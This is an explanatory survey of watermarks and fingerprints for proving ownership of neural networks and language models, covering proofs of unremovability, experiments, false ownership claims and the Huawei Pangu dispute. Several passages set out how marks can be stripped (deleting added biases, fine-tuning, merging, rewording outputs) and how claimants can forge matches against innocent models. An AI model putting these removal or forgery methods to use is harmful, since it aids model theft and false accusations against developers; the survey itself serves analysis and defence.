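Szyller and Asokan count a drop of more than 30 percentage points as a conflict, so all three combinations failed by their standard, but only the CIFAR-10 watermark became useless. With ten classes and randomly chosen labels, an unrelated model would match about 10 of the 100 answers, and the chance of matching 30 or more is below one in a million. The watermarks for digits and clothing would still have identified a copy, though an adversary would have had to remove far fewer matches to defeat them.

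In models that combined a watermark with adversarial training, the watermark survived but the model became less robust to adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model classified 82% of these examples correctly without a watermark and 65% with one.

The fingerprint in the study, dataset inference, checks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's private training data. It did not conflict with either protection. But Szyller and Asokan found that it could wrongly flag a model trained on separate data of the same kind, so they advise against using it where others may have similar data.

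Several watermarks in one model can also interfere with each other. *PathMark* (2026) marks language models made up of specialist parts by training them to send secret queries along chosen routes through those parts. As the number of watermarks in one model rose from 1 to 16, the success rate for each fell only from 100% to 89%, but false positives from interference between them rose from 2% to 26%. The paper puts the practical limit at five to eight. *MergePrint* (2024) planted 20 sets of queries and answers in one language model and could still verify most of them, including the first. According to the paper, however, planting more requires larger changes to the weights, which could make the model worse.

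A watermark and a fingerprint should be easier to combine. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) found no earlier study of that pair, but it offers a general rule for predicting conflicts. A later protection can spoil an earlier one by overriding its changes or by removing a weakness it relies on. Across 30 previously unstudied combinations, the rule's balanced accuracy, which weights conflicting and compatible combinations equally, was 86%.

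A fingerprint changes nothing in the model, so it can't damage a watermark that is already there. Adding a watermark after computing the fingerprint is riskier. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training disables one kind of fingerprint made from adversarial examples, and frontier stitching, a watermarking method, also trains the model on such examples. An owner who wants both should therefore add the watermark first and compute the fingerprint from the finished model.

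## What has been proved about watermarks that cannot be removed

A proof can rule out every attack by adversaries who fit its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas an experiment can only show that a watermark survived the attacks that were tried. In 2024, Christ and colleagues published such a proof for their watermark in the biases of a language model's last layer.

### The removal game

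Christ and colleagues define removal as a game between an adversary and a challenger, who plays the owner:

1. The challenger generates a secret key.
2. The challenger takes an original model and uses the key to make a watermarked version.
3. The adversary receives the watermarked version and produces a model of its own.
4. The adversary wins if the ownership test fails on its model and the model's loss of quality, compared with the original, stays within a set limit.

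A watermark is unremovable if every efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of winning. "Efficient" means the adversary's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, a number that sets how hard the scheme should be to break. "Negligible" means the chance of winning shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The definition therefore describes how the chance of winning changes as the security parameter grows, and gives no figure for a particular model. A separate condition, soundness, requires that the test almost never detect the watermark in a model chosen independently of the key.

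### Hiding the way back

The last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each token's score. These biases form a list w of n numbers, where n is the size of the vocabulary. The owner draws a key Δ, a list of n numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and releases the model with biases w′ = w + Δ.

A verifier who can read a suspect model's biases, z, computes an inner product:

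score = (z − w)·Δ

To compute the score, the test multiplies each entry of z − w by the matching entry of Δ and adds up the products. For an unchanged copy, z − w equals Δ, so the score is about ε²n. For an unrelated model, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The test succeeds if the score exceeds a set fraction of ε²n and z is not too far from w′.

A verifier who sees only text can test for the watermark by adding up the entries of Δ for the distinct tokens in it, because the watermark makes tokens with positive entries more common. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a reply contains 100 distinct tokens. For unrelated text, the sum averages 0 with a standard deviation of 5. If a marked model always chose among many equally likely tokens, the sum would be about 25. Real text gives a weaker signal because grammar and meaning often allow only a few tokens.

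The proof treats each list of biases as a point in n-dimensional space. Planting the watermark moves the model from w to w′, a distance of about ε√n. To make the weight test fail, the adversary has to cross a boundary between the two points, perpendicular to the line joining them. A short step towards w would be enough, but the adversary doesn't know which direction that is. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the right one, so if the adversary guesses, only about 1/√n of the step's length is towards w.

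If the adversary moves the biases by a distance d, the score becomes roughly

ε²n + d·ε·g

where g is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The adversary needs d·g to be about −εn, and g is rarely far from zero, so d must be very large. Christ and colleagues prove that an adversary whose model stays within a distance of order εn/√(log n) has a negligible chance of success.

| Distance | Order | Value for n = 50,000 |
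|---|---|---|
| Planting the watermark | ε√n | 224ε |
| Removing it without knowing w | εn/√(log n) | 15,200ε |

With natural logarithms, the second distance is 68 times the first. This calculation ignores constant factors, which can matter a lot at this size. If the cut-off were half of ε²n, a blind move of 15,200ε would have a 5% chance of success. To keep that chance below one in a million, the limit would have to be about 5,300ε, or 24 times the planting distance.

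Even that limit would be generous to the adversary. At ε = 0.5, every bias could change by about 12, and random changes of that size would leave a model unable to write sensible text.

### What the adversary must not know

The theorem assumes that an adversary who has seen the marked model believes the original biases are normally distributed around the marked ones, with standard deviation ε. An adversary would believe this if they had considered every value of the biases equally likely before seeing the model.

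Real adversaries know more than the theorem assumes. Suppose the adversary knows only that the original biases are centered on zero with standard deviation s. It can set every bias to zero, which erases Δ and moves the model about s√n from the original. For n = 50,000, this is within the theorem's limit of 15,200ε as long as s is less than 68ε. So the adversary wins the game unless the original biases are spread far more widely than the noise.

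For most current models, the adversary knows the original last-layer biases exactly, because these models have none. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that no prominent open model has biases in its last layer, and *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama, Qwen and Mistral as examples. An owner who wants to use the scheme must add biases, and an adversary can delete them. Deleting them restores the original model exactly, with no training or loss of utility.

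Measuring quality as distance can also count a model as bad when its output is unchanged. A language model's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding the same number to every bias doesn't change them. With ε at 0.5 and n at 50,000 tokens, an adversary could add 56 to every bias and move the model a distance of about 12,500. The weight test rejects models that are too far from the marked one, and the limit in the soundness proof is εn/2, which is also 12,500 here. The adversary would lose the formal game, because the model would be too far from the original to count as good. But the adversary would still have a perfect working copy that the test fails to detect. A verifier could undo the shift by subtracting the average bias before running the test.

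The theorem about text is even narrower, because it covers only changes to the last layer's biases. Christ and colleagues argue that an adversary who succeeded by changing other layers could use the result to work out how to succeed by changing only the biases, but they leave the proof to future work. They also assume that the text contains enough distinct tokens, that the model often had many plausible tokens to choose from, and that the tokens' entries in Δ are independent.

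### When an unmarked version exists

If the owner has released an earlier version of the model without a watermark, the adversary can copy its biases into the new model. This removes the mark and keeps the owner's improvements in the other layers. In the formal game, this works as long as the old and new biases are within the allowed distance of each other. In practice, the other layers may have adapted to the new biases, so the adversary might need to repair the model with a little training. An owner who relies on this kind of mark should therefore add it before releasing any version.

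In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) put the mark in a part of the model that the adversary can't simply delete, the matrix that computes the token scores. They alter it so that the favoured tokens also vary with the context. When they reset the matrix and retrained it on 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. But like Christ and colleagues' scheme, theirs needs the original weights to stay secret, so they say it can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

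The adversary could also merge the marked model with an unmarked one by averaging their weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) found that merging with the unmarked original weakened a watermark more, in most cases, than the merges developers usually make. The researchers trained a watermark to withstand this by simulating such a merge at every training step. With one common merging method, this training raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average, but they have no proof that the mark cannot be removed.

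### How the watermark fared in tests

Christ and colleagues tested their scheme on OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, language models that were already old at the time. The models wrote stories, essays and code in replies of up to 300 tokens. Another language model rated the quality of the replies out of 100, and unmarked ones averaged about 60. On the smaller model, the text test detected at least 80% of marked replies when ε was 0.5 or more.

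The simulated adversary added further random noise to the biases of the larger model. With noise as strong as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. With noise twice as strong as the watermark and ε at 1, quality fell to zero, while the test still detected at least half the replies. Noise five times as strong as the watermark ruined the model in most settings. That noise would have shifted the weight test's score by only about 2% for a vocabulary of 50,000, but it weakened the text test because the model repeated itself and used few distinct tokens.

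These results fit the theorem, but the attack was the blind one that the theorem already covers. With ε at 0.3, the proof's bound on missed detections is also uninformative until a reply has about 125 distinct tokens, and most replies had fewer than 100.

Gloaguen and colleagues later tried more ordinary changes on Llama 2 7B, with ε set to 0.6. They set the text test's false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it wrongly flags, to 5%.

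| Change to the marked model | Replies detected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 7.5 |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 93% | 7.5 |
| Merge dominated by the unmarked model | 35% | 6.8 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 94% | 7.3 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 62% | 7.4 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 24% | 7.1 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 23% | 7.0 |

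Five hundred steps of ordinary training removed most of the signal, and perplexity improved slightly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because full fine-tuning changes every layer. The web text also shows how common each token should be, the kind of knowledge the theorem assumes the adversary lacks. LoRA weakened the signal less, since it doesn't modify the added biases directly.

A detection rate of 24% might still be useful to a verifier who combines many replies. But this watermark favours the same tokens everywhere, and English texts share many common words. If those words happened to have positive entries in Δ, an unrelated model could score highly repeatedly. The verifier would need to run the same prompts through unrelated models before drawing a conclusion.

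If the noise is added to weights that the model already has, the adversary can't simply delete it. *GaussMark* (2025) does this, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that it survived full fine-tuning somewhat better: 48% of replies were detected after 500 steps and 29% after 2,500. In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, OpenStamp withstood LoRA fine-tuning on web text better than either scheme. After instruction fine-tuning, though, it did no better than Christ and colleagues' scheme on replies to instructions, and about 70% were detected for each.

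### An adversary who can recognise good text

By contrast, *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an adversary can remove any watermark in a model's outputs without lowering their quality if two conditions hold. First, the adversary can judge whether a reply is at least as good as the original. Second, it can make small random changes that often preserve quality and, when repeated many times, can reach a wide range of good replies.

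The adversary starts with a watermarked reply, replaces a few words at random, keeps the change if the new reply is good enough, and repeats. The meaning can change a lot, as long as the reply still answers the prompt well. If the test rarely flags unmarked text, only a small share of all good replies can count as watermarked, so after enough random changes the reply will almost certainly fall outside that share. The adversary doesn't need to know the key, or even which scheme the owner used.

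Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on three text watermarks in Llama 2 7B. One of them favours a fixed list of tokens, much like Christ and colleagues' scheme. The attack lowered that watermark's average detection score from 8.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above the level for unmarked text. GPT-4 rated the altered replies only slightly below the originals, at −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this average covered only the replies on which the attack had succeeded. A score of 1.5 is too low to flag a single reply. If a verifier combined many replies, the host would need a longer walk and would have to spend that extra computation on every reply.

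The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the adversary knows. Christ and colleagues cite the earlier result as a reason to limit what their adversary knows about good text. For watermarks that the verifier reads from text, the conditions of Zhang and colleagues seem more realistic, because a model can rate its own replies and a much weaker model can suggest the small changes. But rewording replies leaves the weights unchanged, so their result doesn't apply to a verifier who can read the weights.

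### A guarantee within a fixed distance

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a watermark developed at the University of Maryland with Adobe. The watermark is certified to survive any change that moves the weights less than a stated distance, no matter what the adversary knows.

The owner trains an image classifier to give planted answers to a set of secret queries. The verifier then makes many copies of the suspect model, adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, and records the median share of planted answers. This requires white-box access for the verifier. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the adversary has moved the weights by less than r, then

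median after the change ≥ the p-th quantile before the change, where p = Φ(−r/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For r = σ = 1, p is 16%. So if at least 84% of the noisy copies originally gave at least half the planted answers, at least half the copies will still do so after any change shorter than 1. This is because moving the centre of a normal distribution by one standard deviation can raise the probability of an outcome from 16% to at most 50%.

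For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, Bansal and colleagues guaranteed that all the planted answers would survive if the weights moved a distance of up to 0.6. The guarantee fell to 51% of the answers at a distance of 1 and 5% at 1.2. Training the watermark to withstand noise lowered the classifier's accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. More noise extended the guarantee to larger distances but lowered accuracy further.

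These distances are small compared with the changes an adversary would normally make. One pass of fine-tuning on the adversary's data moved the weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and 19.93 at a higher one. At the low rate, the adversary would leave the certified region after about a third of a pass. Bansal and colleagues argue that no meaningful guarantee could extend beyond 1.8, because a change of that length in the worst direction reduces the classifier to guessing. But much longer changes in other directions can do little harm, so distance is a poor measure of damage to the classifier.

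The noisy test often worked well beyond its guarantee. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it recovered every planted answer, while queries without added noise recovered only about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. But a distillation attack that also penalised large weights reduced the noisy test's recovery rate to zero on all three datasets.

An adversary can move the weights outside the certified region without changing what the model does. For example, a neuron that contributes 5·ReLU(4x) to the output can be rewritten as 0.05·ReLU(400x), which computes the same function but moves the weights by 396. When the verifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the original outgoing weight of 5 almost always stays positive, but the rewritten weight of 0.05 becomes negative 48% of the time, which reverses the sign of the neuron's contribution. Rewriting neurons this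 way throughout the network could make the noisy test fail.

Reordering the neurons can also move the weights a long way, but it doesn't affect the noisy test, because every weight receives the same kind of noise. To handle rescaling, the verifier could restore the weights to a standard scale before adding noise. It could also send the secret queries to the model without noise, since the rewriting doesn't change those answers.

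The university announced the work under the headline *UMD Researchers Create Unremovable Watermark to Secure Intellectual Property*. In Nunez's article, Tom Goldstein, one of the researchers, said more narrowly that the proof rules out removal by small changes to the weights. He added that only a "very large" change could remove the mark, which is misleading because ordinary fine-tuning quickly moves the weights outside the certified region.

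### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, asked which learning tasks allow a watermark at all. They proved that every classification task a model can learn must allow at least one of three things:

- **A watermark**: secret queries that look like ordinary inputs. Someone who relies on the owner's model gets many of them wrong, while someone who trained a model independently can answer them well.
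- **An adversarial defence**: a way to build a model that either answers malicious inputs well or detects that someone is attacking it.
- **A transferable attack**: inputs that look ordinary but cause many errors in every model built with the same resources, including independently trained ones.

The proof considers a game between an owner who designs secret queries and an adversary who tries to answer or detect them. If the adversary does well, its strategy can serve as a defence against malicious inputs. If it does badly, the owner has queries that are hard to detect and answer. These queries form a watermark if independently trained models can answer them, and a transferable attack otherwise.

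Głuch and colleagues construct tasks that allow both a watermark and a defence, so the theorem doesn't imply the conflict that Szyller and Asokan measured between watermarks and adversarial training. For the third possibility, Głuch and colleagues construct a task in which half the inputs are encrypted. The attacker finds a point that is hard to classify and encrypts it, so other models can't detect that it is unusual.

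The result covers only planted answers in classifiers. It doesn't cover fingerprints, text generation, or marks that a verifier reads from the weights. The owner of a particular model also can't use it to determine which of the three possibilities applies.

Its guarantee against removal is also very weak. If the owner uses computing resources S, the guarantee covers only adversaries with less than about √S/log S. For an owner who uses 10²⁴ operations for training, this means, ignoring constants, adversaries who use fewer than 10¹² operations, which a modern graphics processor can perform in less than a second.

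## False ownership claims and how a dispute is judged

Even a watermark that nobody could remove would be poor evidence if independently trained models also tested positive for it. A dishonest claimant could use such a test to accuse an innocent developer. A real copier could challenge the evidence by showing a court that a model known to be independent also tests positive.

Researchers usually measure false positives with queries and keys that they chose honestly. A dishonest claimant would choose the ones most likely to match, so a low measured rate is weak evidence that a deliberate false claim would fail.

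### Queries that many models answer alike

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* describes a forgery that works even if every claimant must register their secret queries before the suspect model exists. The claimant trains a model and several helper models on data similar to what other developers will use, then slightly changes the pixels of 100 ordinary pictures until the models mislabel them. Other models trained on similar data will often mislabel the same pictures. The claimant registers the pictures and their wrong labels as if they were a watermark, then waits for someone to release a model that makes the same mistakes.

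The team tested this on six ownership schemes. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the claimant and the innocent developer trained different architectures on separate halves of the data. The team also attacked Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, without knowing its architecture or training data. The table covers five of the schemes. The strict cut-off is the lowest score among the real copies the team made, and the middle cut-off is halfway between that score and the highest score of an independent model.

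| Scheme | CIFAR-10: middle cut-off | CIFAR-10: strict cut-off | Innocent model's match | Faces: strict cut-off | Amazon's match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues' watermark | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% | 59.0% | 68.4% |
| Entangled watermarks | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Watermark with hidden triggers | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 68.0% |
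| Fingerprint from adversarial examples | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% | 36.0% | 68.4% |

The innocent models failed every test at the middle cut-off, which the paper describes as the most sensible choice. The paper also says that the strict cut-off stopped only the attack on hidden triggers, but its table shows that it stopped the attack on DAWN with CIFAR-10 as well. Two of the results against Amazon mean little, because neither hidden triggers nor entangled watermarks worked properly on faces to begin with. With hidden triggers, real copies scored about the same as independent models, and with entangled watermarks they scored lower.

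The attack takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, training ten helper models and making the queries took a little over three hours on one graphics processor. The claimant's own model can also be less accurate than the one being claimed. At the middle cut-off, a classifier with 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3%. But the claimant needs data like the innocent developer's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim.

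A false accuser can also exploit fingerprints that compare two models' outputs, by choosing inputs on which independent models agree. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered pictures to make them unusually easy to classify, so that independent models all gave the same confident, correct answer. With the ModelDiff fingerprint, the distance between two independent classifiers of dog breeds fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. With the Zest fingerprint, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the copies' average of 0.095, so a carefully chosen cut-off might still have cleared the innocent model.

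### Requiring a chosen pattern

FIT-Print counters false claims by requiring the owner to register a target, such as a small logo of 256 black and white squares, and find pictures that make the owner's model reproduce it. In one version, a square is white if the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for a picture and a slightly altered copy is above about 0.92, and black otherwise. A model passes the test if at most 80 of the 256 squares are wrong. If every square were a fair coin toss, an unrelated model would pass about once in a billion tries.

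Shao and colleagues tested both versions on image classifiers and identified all 48 reused models, with no false positives in 144 comparisons between independent ones. IPGuard wrongly flagged 30.6% of the same comparisons. Shao and colleagues also tested a dishonest claimant who searched for pictures that would work on independent models, but the search barely helped.

But the squares aren't fair coin tosses if the claimant chooses the logo and the pictures. An unaltered picture has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so it gives a white square on every model. A claimant could register a logo with 176 white squares and leave all the pictures unaltered, and every model would pass. The verifier could prevent this by requiring a random logo with 128 squares of each colour. Unaltered pictures would still match all the white squares, so the claimant would need only 48 of the 128 black ones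 to pass. Pictures that fool many models at once might be enough to get those. The verifier would have to check the claimant's pictures on independent models, regardless of the coin-toss calculation.

### Fitting a key to somebody else's model

A claimant who can read an innocent developer's weights may be able to invent a key that finds a message in them. This is very easy with Uchida and colleagues' watermark, where the key is a matrix and each row reads one bit of the message. If a row gives the wrong bit, the claimant reverses the sign of every number in that row to get the right one. The claimant can therefore read any message from any model without changing its weights.

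Passport layers were an early attempt to stop this, by making the network work properly only with the owner's secret numbers. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* recounts how Yiming Chen and colleagues found a way to make substitute passports in 2023. Their attack works because a network can be accurate with quite different scaling factors. Chen and colleagues did not consider registration, which would have shown that the substitute was newer than the original.

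A thief can also plant a second mark in a stolen copy and claim to be the owner. The verifier can ask each side for a version that carries only its own mark, and can also look at earlier versions. Russinovich and colleagues, who developed Chain & Hash, give the example of a company that publishes a model, a second developer who fine-tunes it, and a third who fine-tunes the result. The company and the second developer can both find their marks in the third model. The company settles the dispute by finding its mark in the second developer's model too. This works only if the earlier versions are available and the real owner published or registered first. If a thief steals an unreleased model and registers it before the owner does, the thief will have the earlier date.

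### What a hash prevents

NeuralMark, by Yao and colleagues, blocks this kind of adjustment by making the message a hash of the secret key. A claimant who reverses a single sign in the key gets a completely different message, so fitting the key bit by bit no longer works. The only general method left is to try new keys until one fits. If the hash behaves randomly, each try has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching 88.29% of the bits. At a billion tries a second, the search would take about 10²² years.

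The hash has to cover every choice that could help a forger. Yao and colleagues show that if it fixes only the message, a claimant can forge a watermark by choosing which weights carry that message. The claimant takes a simple key that extracts the sign of each selected weight, computes the key's hash, and selects weights whose signs match the hash. NeuralMark prevents this by using the hash to select the weights as well.

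In Chain & Hash, the owner of a language model writes a set of questions and a list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The required reply to each question comes from a hash of that question, all the other questions and the whole list, so changing one question changes the required replies to all of them. With ten questions, the chance of matching every reply by luck is at most 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴.

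However, the published test requires only two correct replies out of ten. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that an unmarked model would pass about 4.5 times in 100,000, based on how often such models gave the chosen replies. That estimate assumes the claimant chose the questions honestly. A dishonest claimant could pick ten questions that most models answer with a phrase from the list, such as requests to agree with something obvious. For each question, the hash then has a 1 in 256 chance of selecting the reply that models already give. If fewer than two match, the claimant can reorder the list and compute the hashes again, without querying any model.

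The table shows how long this search would take on average at a million tries a second.

| Correct replies required | Chance per try | Average search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1 in 1,500 | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 4 of 10 | 1 in 21 million | 21 seconds |
| 6 of 10 | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 16 days |
| 8 of 10 | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ | 13,000 years |
| 20 of 100 | 1 in 4 × 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ years |

Because the forged questions work on many models, the claimant could register them before the innocent model existed. Requiring eight correct replies out of ten would stop the search for forged questions but make the mark easy to remove. When Russinovich and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, only two of the ten planted replies survived. Requiring 20 correct replies out of 100 keeps the threshold at that same share but makes forgery infeasible. The researchers report that planting 100 questions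 also helped the mark withstand changes to the model's instructions, although each pass of training required more computation.

Alternatively, a registrar could add a random number to the hash after receiving the questions and the list. The claimant would then get one try per registration, and the owner would have to register before training the model. This requires an honest registrar who limits the number of registrations.

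### Registration, referees and cut-offs

Registering sealed and dated evidence prevents a claimant from designing it around a model that already exists. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* reports no known model registered this way. Without a date, forgery is even easier, because the claimant can query the innocent model directly and find images that fool only that model. Testing those images on other independent models would not reveal the forgery.

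With dated evidence, the verifier can run the claimant's queries on several independent models and reject any set that flags them all as stolen. This tests the claimant's own queries, whereas the verifier in the false-claims study set general cut-offs in advance using honestly made queries, so the cut-offs did not apply to dishonest ones. The verifier also has to keep the independent models away from claimants, because someone who could query them often enough could train imitations and use them to design queries that flag other models but not the independent ones.

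Alternatively, the verifier could create the queries. For a fingerprint, the verifier can do this after a dispute starts, and the owner needs to register only the model beforehand. For a watermark, the verifier must supply the queries before the owner trains the model, which makes the verifier a bottleneck even though most models are never disputed. A cryptographic proof that the owner followed the right procedure doesn't solve the problem for watermarks, because a dishonest owner could choose bad queries before the part of the procedure that the proof covers.

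Innocent developers can also protect themselves by training their models to resist altered pictures. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this reduced the false match from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times longer. The reduced match was still above the 29.0% middle cut-off for Adi and colleagues' watermark.

### From suspicion to inspection

Several authors expect a two-step procedure in which the owner first queries the service, then uses the results to justify a legally compelled inspection of the weights. False positives from the queries do little harm as long as an innocent developer faces only a confidential inspection. The inspection needs a much lower false positive rate because it may decide the case.

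The procedure works only if someone can compel the inspection. Shao and colleagues' scheme relies on a trusted verifier, but they acknowledge that there are "no mature legal provisions" for one. If the host refuses to hand over the weights, or operates in a country whose courts won't help, the owner's only evidence is the model's answers to queries. The owner then has to prove the whole case with a test designed to raise suspicion, and the host can filter every query and answer.

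If a host refuses to show its weights, a court might hold the refusal against it. That would be risky if the evidence from querying the model were weak, since an innocent company also has good reasons not to show its weights to a competitor. A dishonest claimant could even use a forged match to get access to a rival's model. Having a neutral expert inspect the weights would reduce this danger, as would requiring the claimant to register the evidence in advance and first show that it doesn't match independent models.

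### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

A public accusation against Huawei in 2025 did not need the first step, because the weights of both models were already available. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model made up of specialist parts, on June 30. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Alibaba did not make the accusation.

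*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple fingerprint. For each layer, it measures the spread (standard deviation) of the numbers in each of the four attention matrices. This gives four curves that show how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The test puts the curves on a common scale, then calculates how closely two models' curves correlate.

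The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also showed that the curves changed little in models known to derive from others. One of these was a model that Alibaba had expanded into specialist parts, as Yoon's group alleged Huawei had done.

Huawei denied the accusation the next day. Its AI lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, TMTPost, 2025). Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai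 Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but as in the Llama3-V case, code can be copied without the weights.

The 0.927 correlation is suggestive but much weaker evidence than it sounds. Any two steadily rising curves will correlate strongly. If the spread in four successive layers is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 2, 3, 5 and 6 in another, the correlation is 0.99. Correlations among Qwen models, including ones of different sizes, reached 0.9, so similar training methods may be enough to produce a score close to Pangu's. Twelve models are also too few to show how often models from unrelated developers would score this high. The paper introduced the fingerprint and the accusation together, so readers couldn't tell whether the fingerprint's makers had tried other measurements that didn't single out Pangu.

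Zeng and colleagues, who developed AWM, warned that this kind of statistic might produce false positives. This doesn't clear Huawei, because a score as high as Pangu's might still be rare among unrelated models. Comparing the weights using a more discriminating method, such as AWM, would be far better evidence either way, and anyone who has downloaded both models can do this.

The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remained. The accusers had not publicly calibrated their test or submitted it to a neutral verifier before naming Huawei. Huawei responded with a statement about how it had trained the model, but outsiders could not check that statement.

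### A public tool for checking where models come from

In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, free software for this kind of comparison (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). The kit is mainly for companies that download models and want to know where they came from. It can compare two models or search a database of about 150 base models for a model's relatives. It needs downloadable weights, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service.

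As Cisco describes it, the kit first compares the models' published settings. If these don't decide the matter, it combines five measurements of the weights:

- how the embeddings of different tokens relate to one another
- how large the embeddings are
- the values in the normalisation layers
- how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer
- the cosine similarity of a sample of the weights themselves

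A combined score of 0.70 or more means the models are probably related. The kit leaves tokenizers out of the score because independent developers often use the same one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it misjudged four. All four involved extreme changes, such as cutting a 12-layer model down to four layers, so the errors appear to have been related pairs that the kit failed to match. Even if it falsely matched none of the 56 unrelated pairs, the true false-positive rate could be around 5%. The listed test cases also include no deliberate disguises, such as reordered neurons, which would spoil the direct comparison of weights.

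A verifier should base an accusation on the score from the weights rather than on the first stage, which compares architecture specifications. Cisco says that the kit can classify two models as related if those specifications are identical, but it also says in the same announcement that settings cannot show whether anyone copied the weights.

Cisco's standard for proving that a model was copied is stricter than the one its software applies. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this standard, a high similarity score is a reason to suspect copying but does not prove it. Proof requires official documents that name the parent model and describe how the developer used it, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative third-party analysis. HonestAGI's correlation alone would not have met this standard.

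Chang and colleagues illustrate the difference with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which openly derive from Qwen. They used behavioural fingerprints from the company VAIL, computed from models' output scores, to find each Nemotron model's 100 closest relatives in a catalogue of 1,159 models. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue but 28.1% of the closest relatives of Nemotron models built on Qwen's weights. For Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights, the figure was still 20.4%. When Cisco's method compared weights in a smaller catalogue, Qwen models made up 11.9% of the closest relatives of Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights, close to Qwen's 12.0% share of that catalogue.

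NVIDIA has disclosed that it used Qwen models to generate training data. This may explain why some of its models behave like Qwen, though Chang and colleagues did not test that explanation. A verifier who relied on behaviour alone could therefore accuse a developer of copying weights when the developer had only trained on another model's text.
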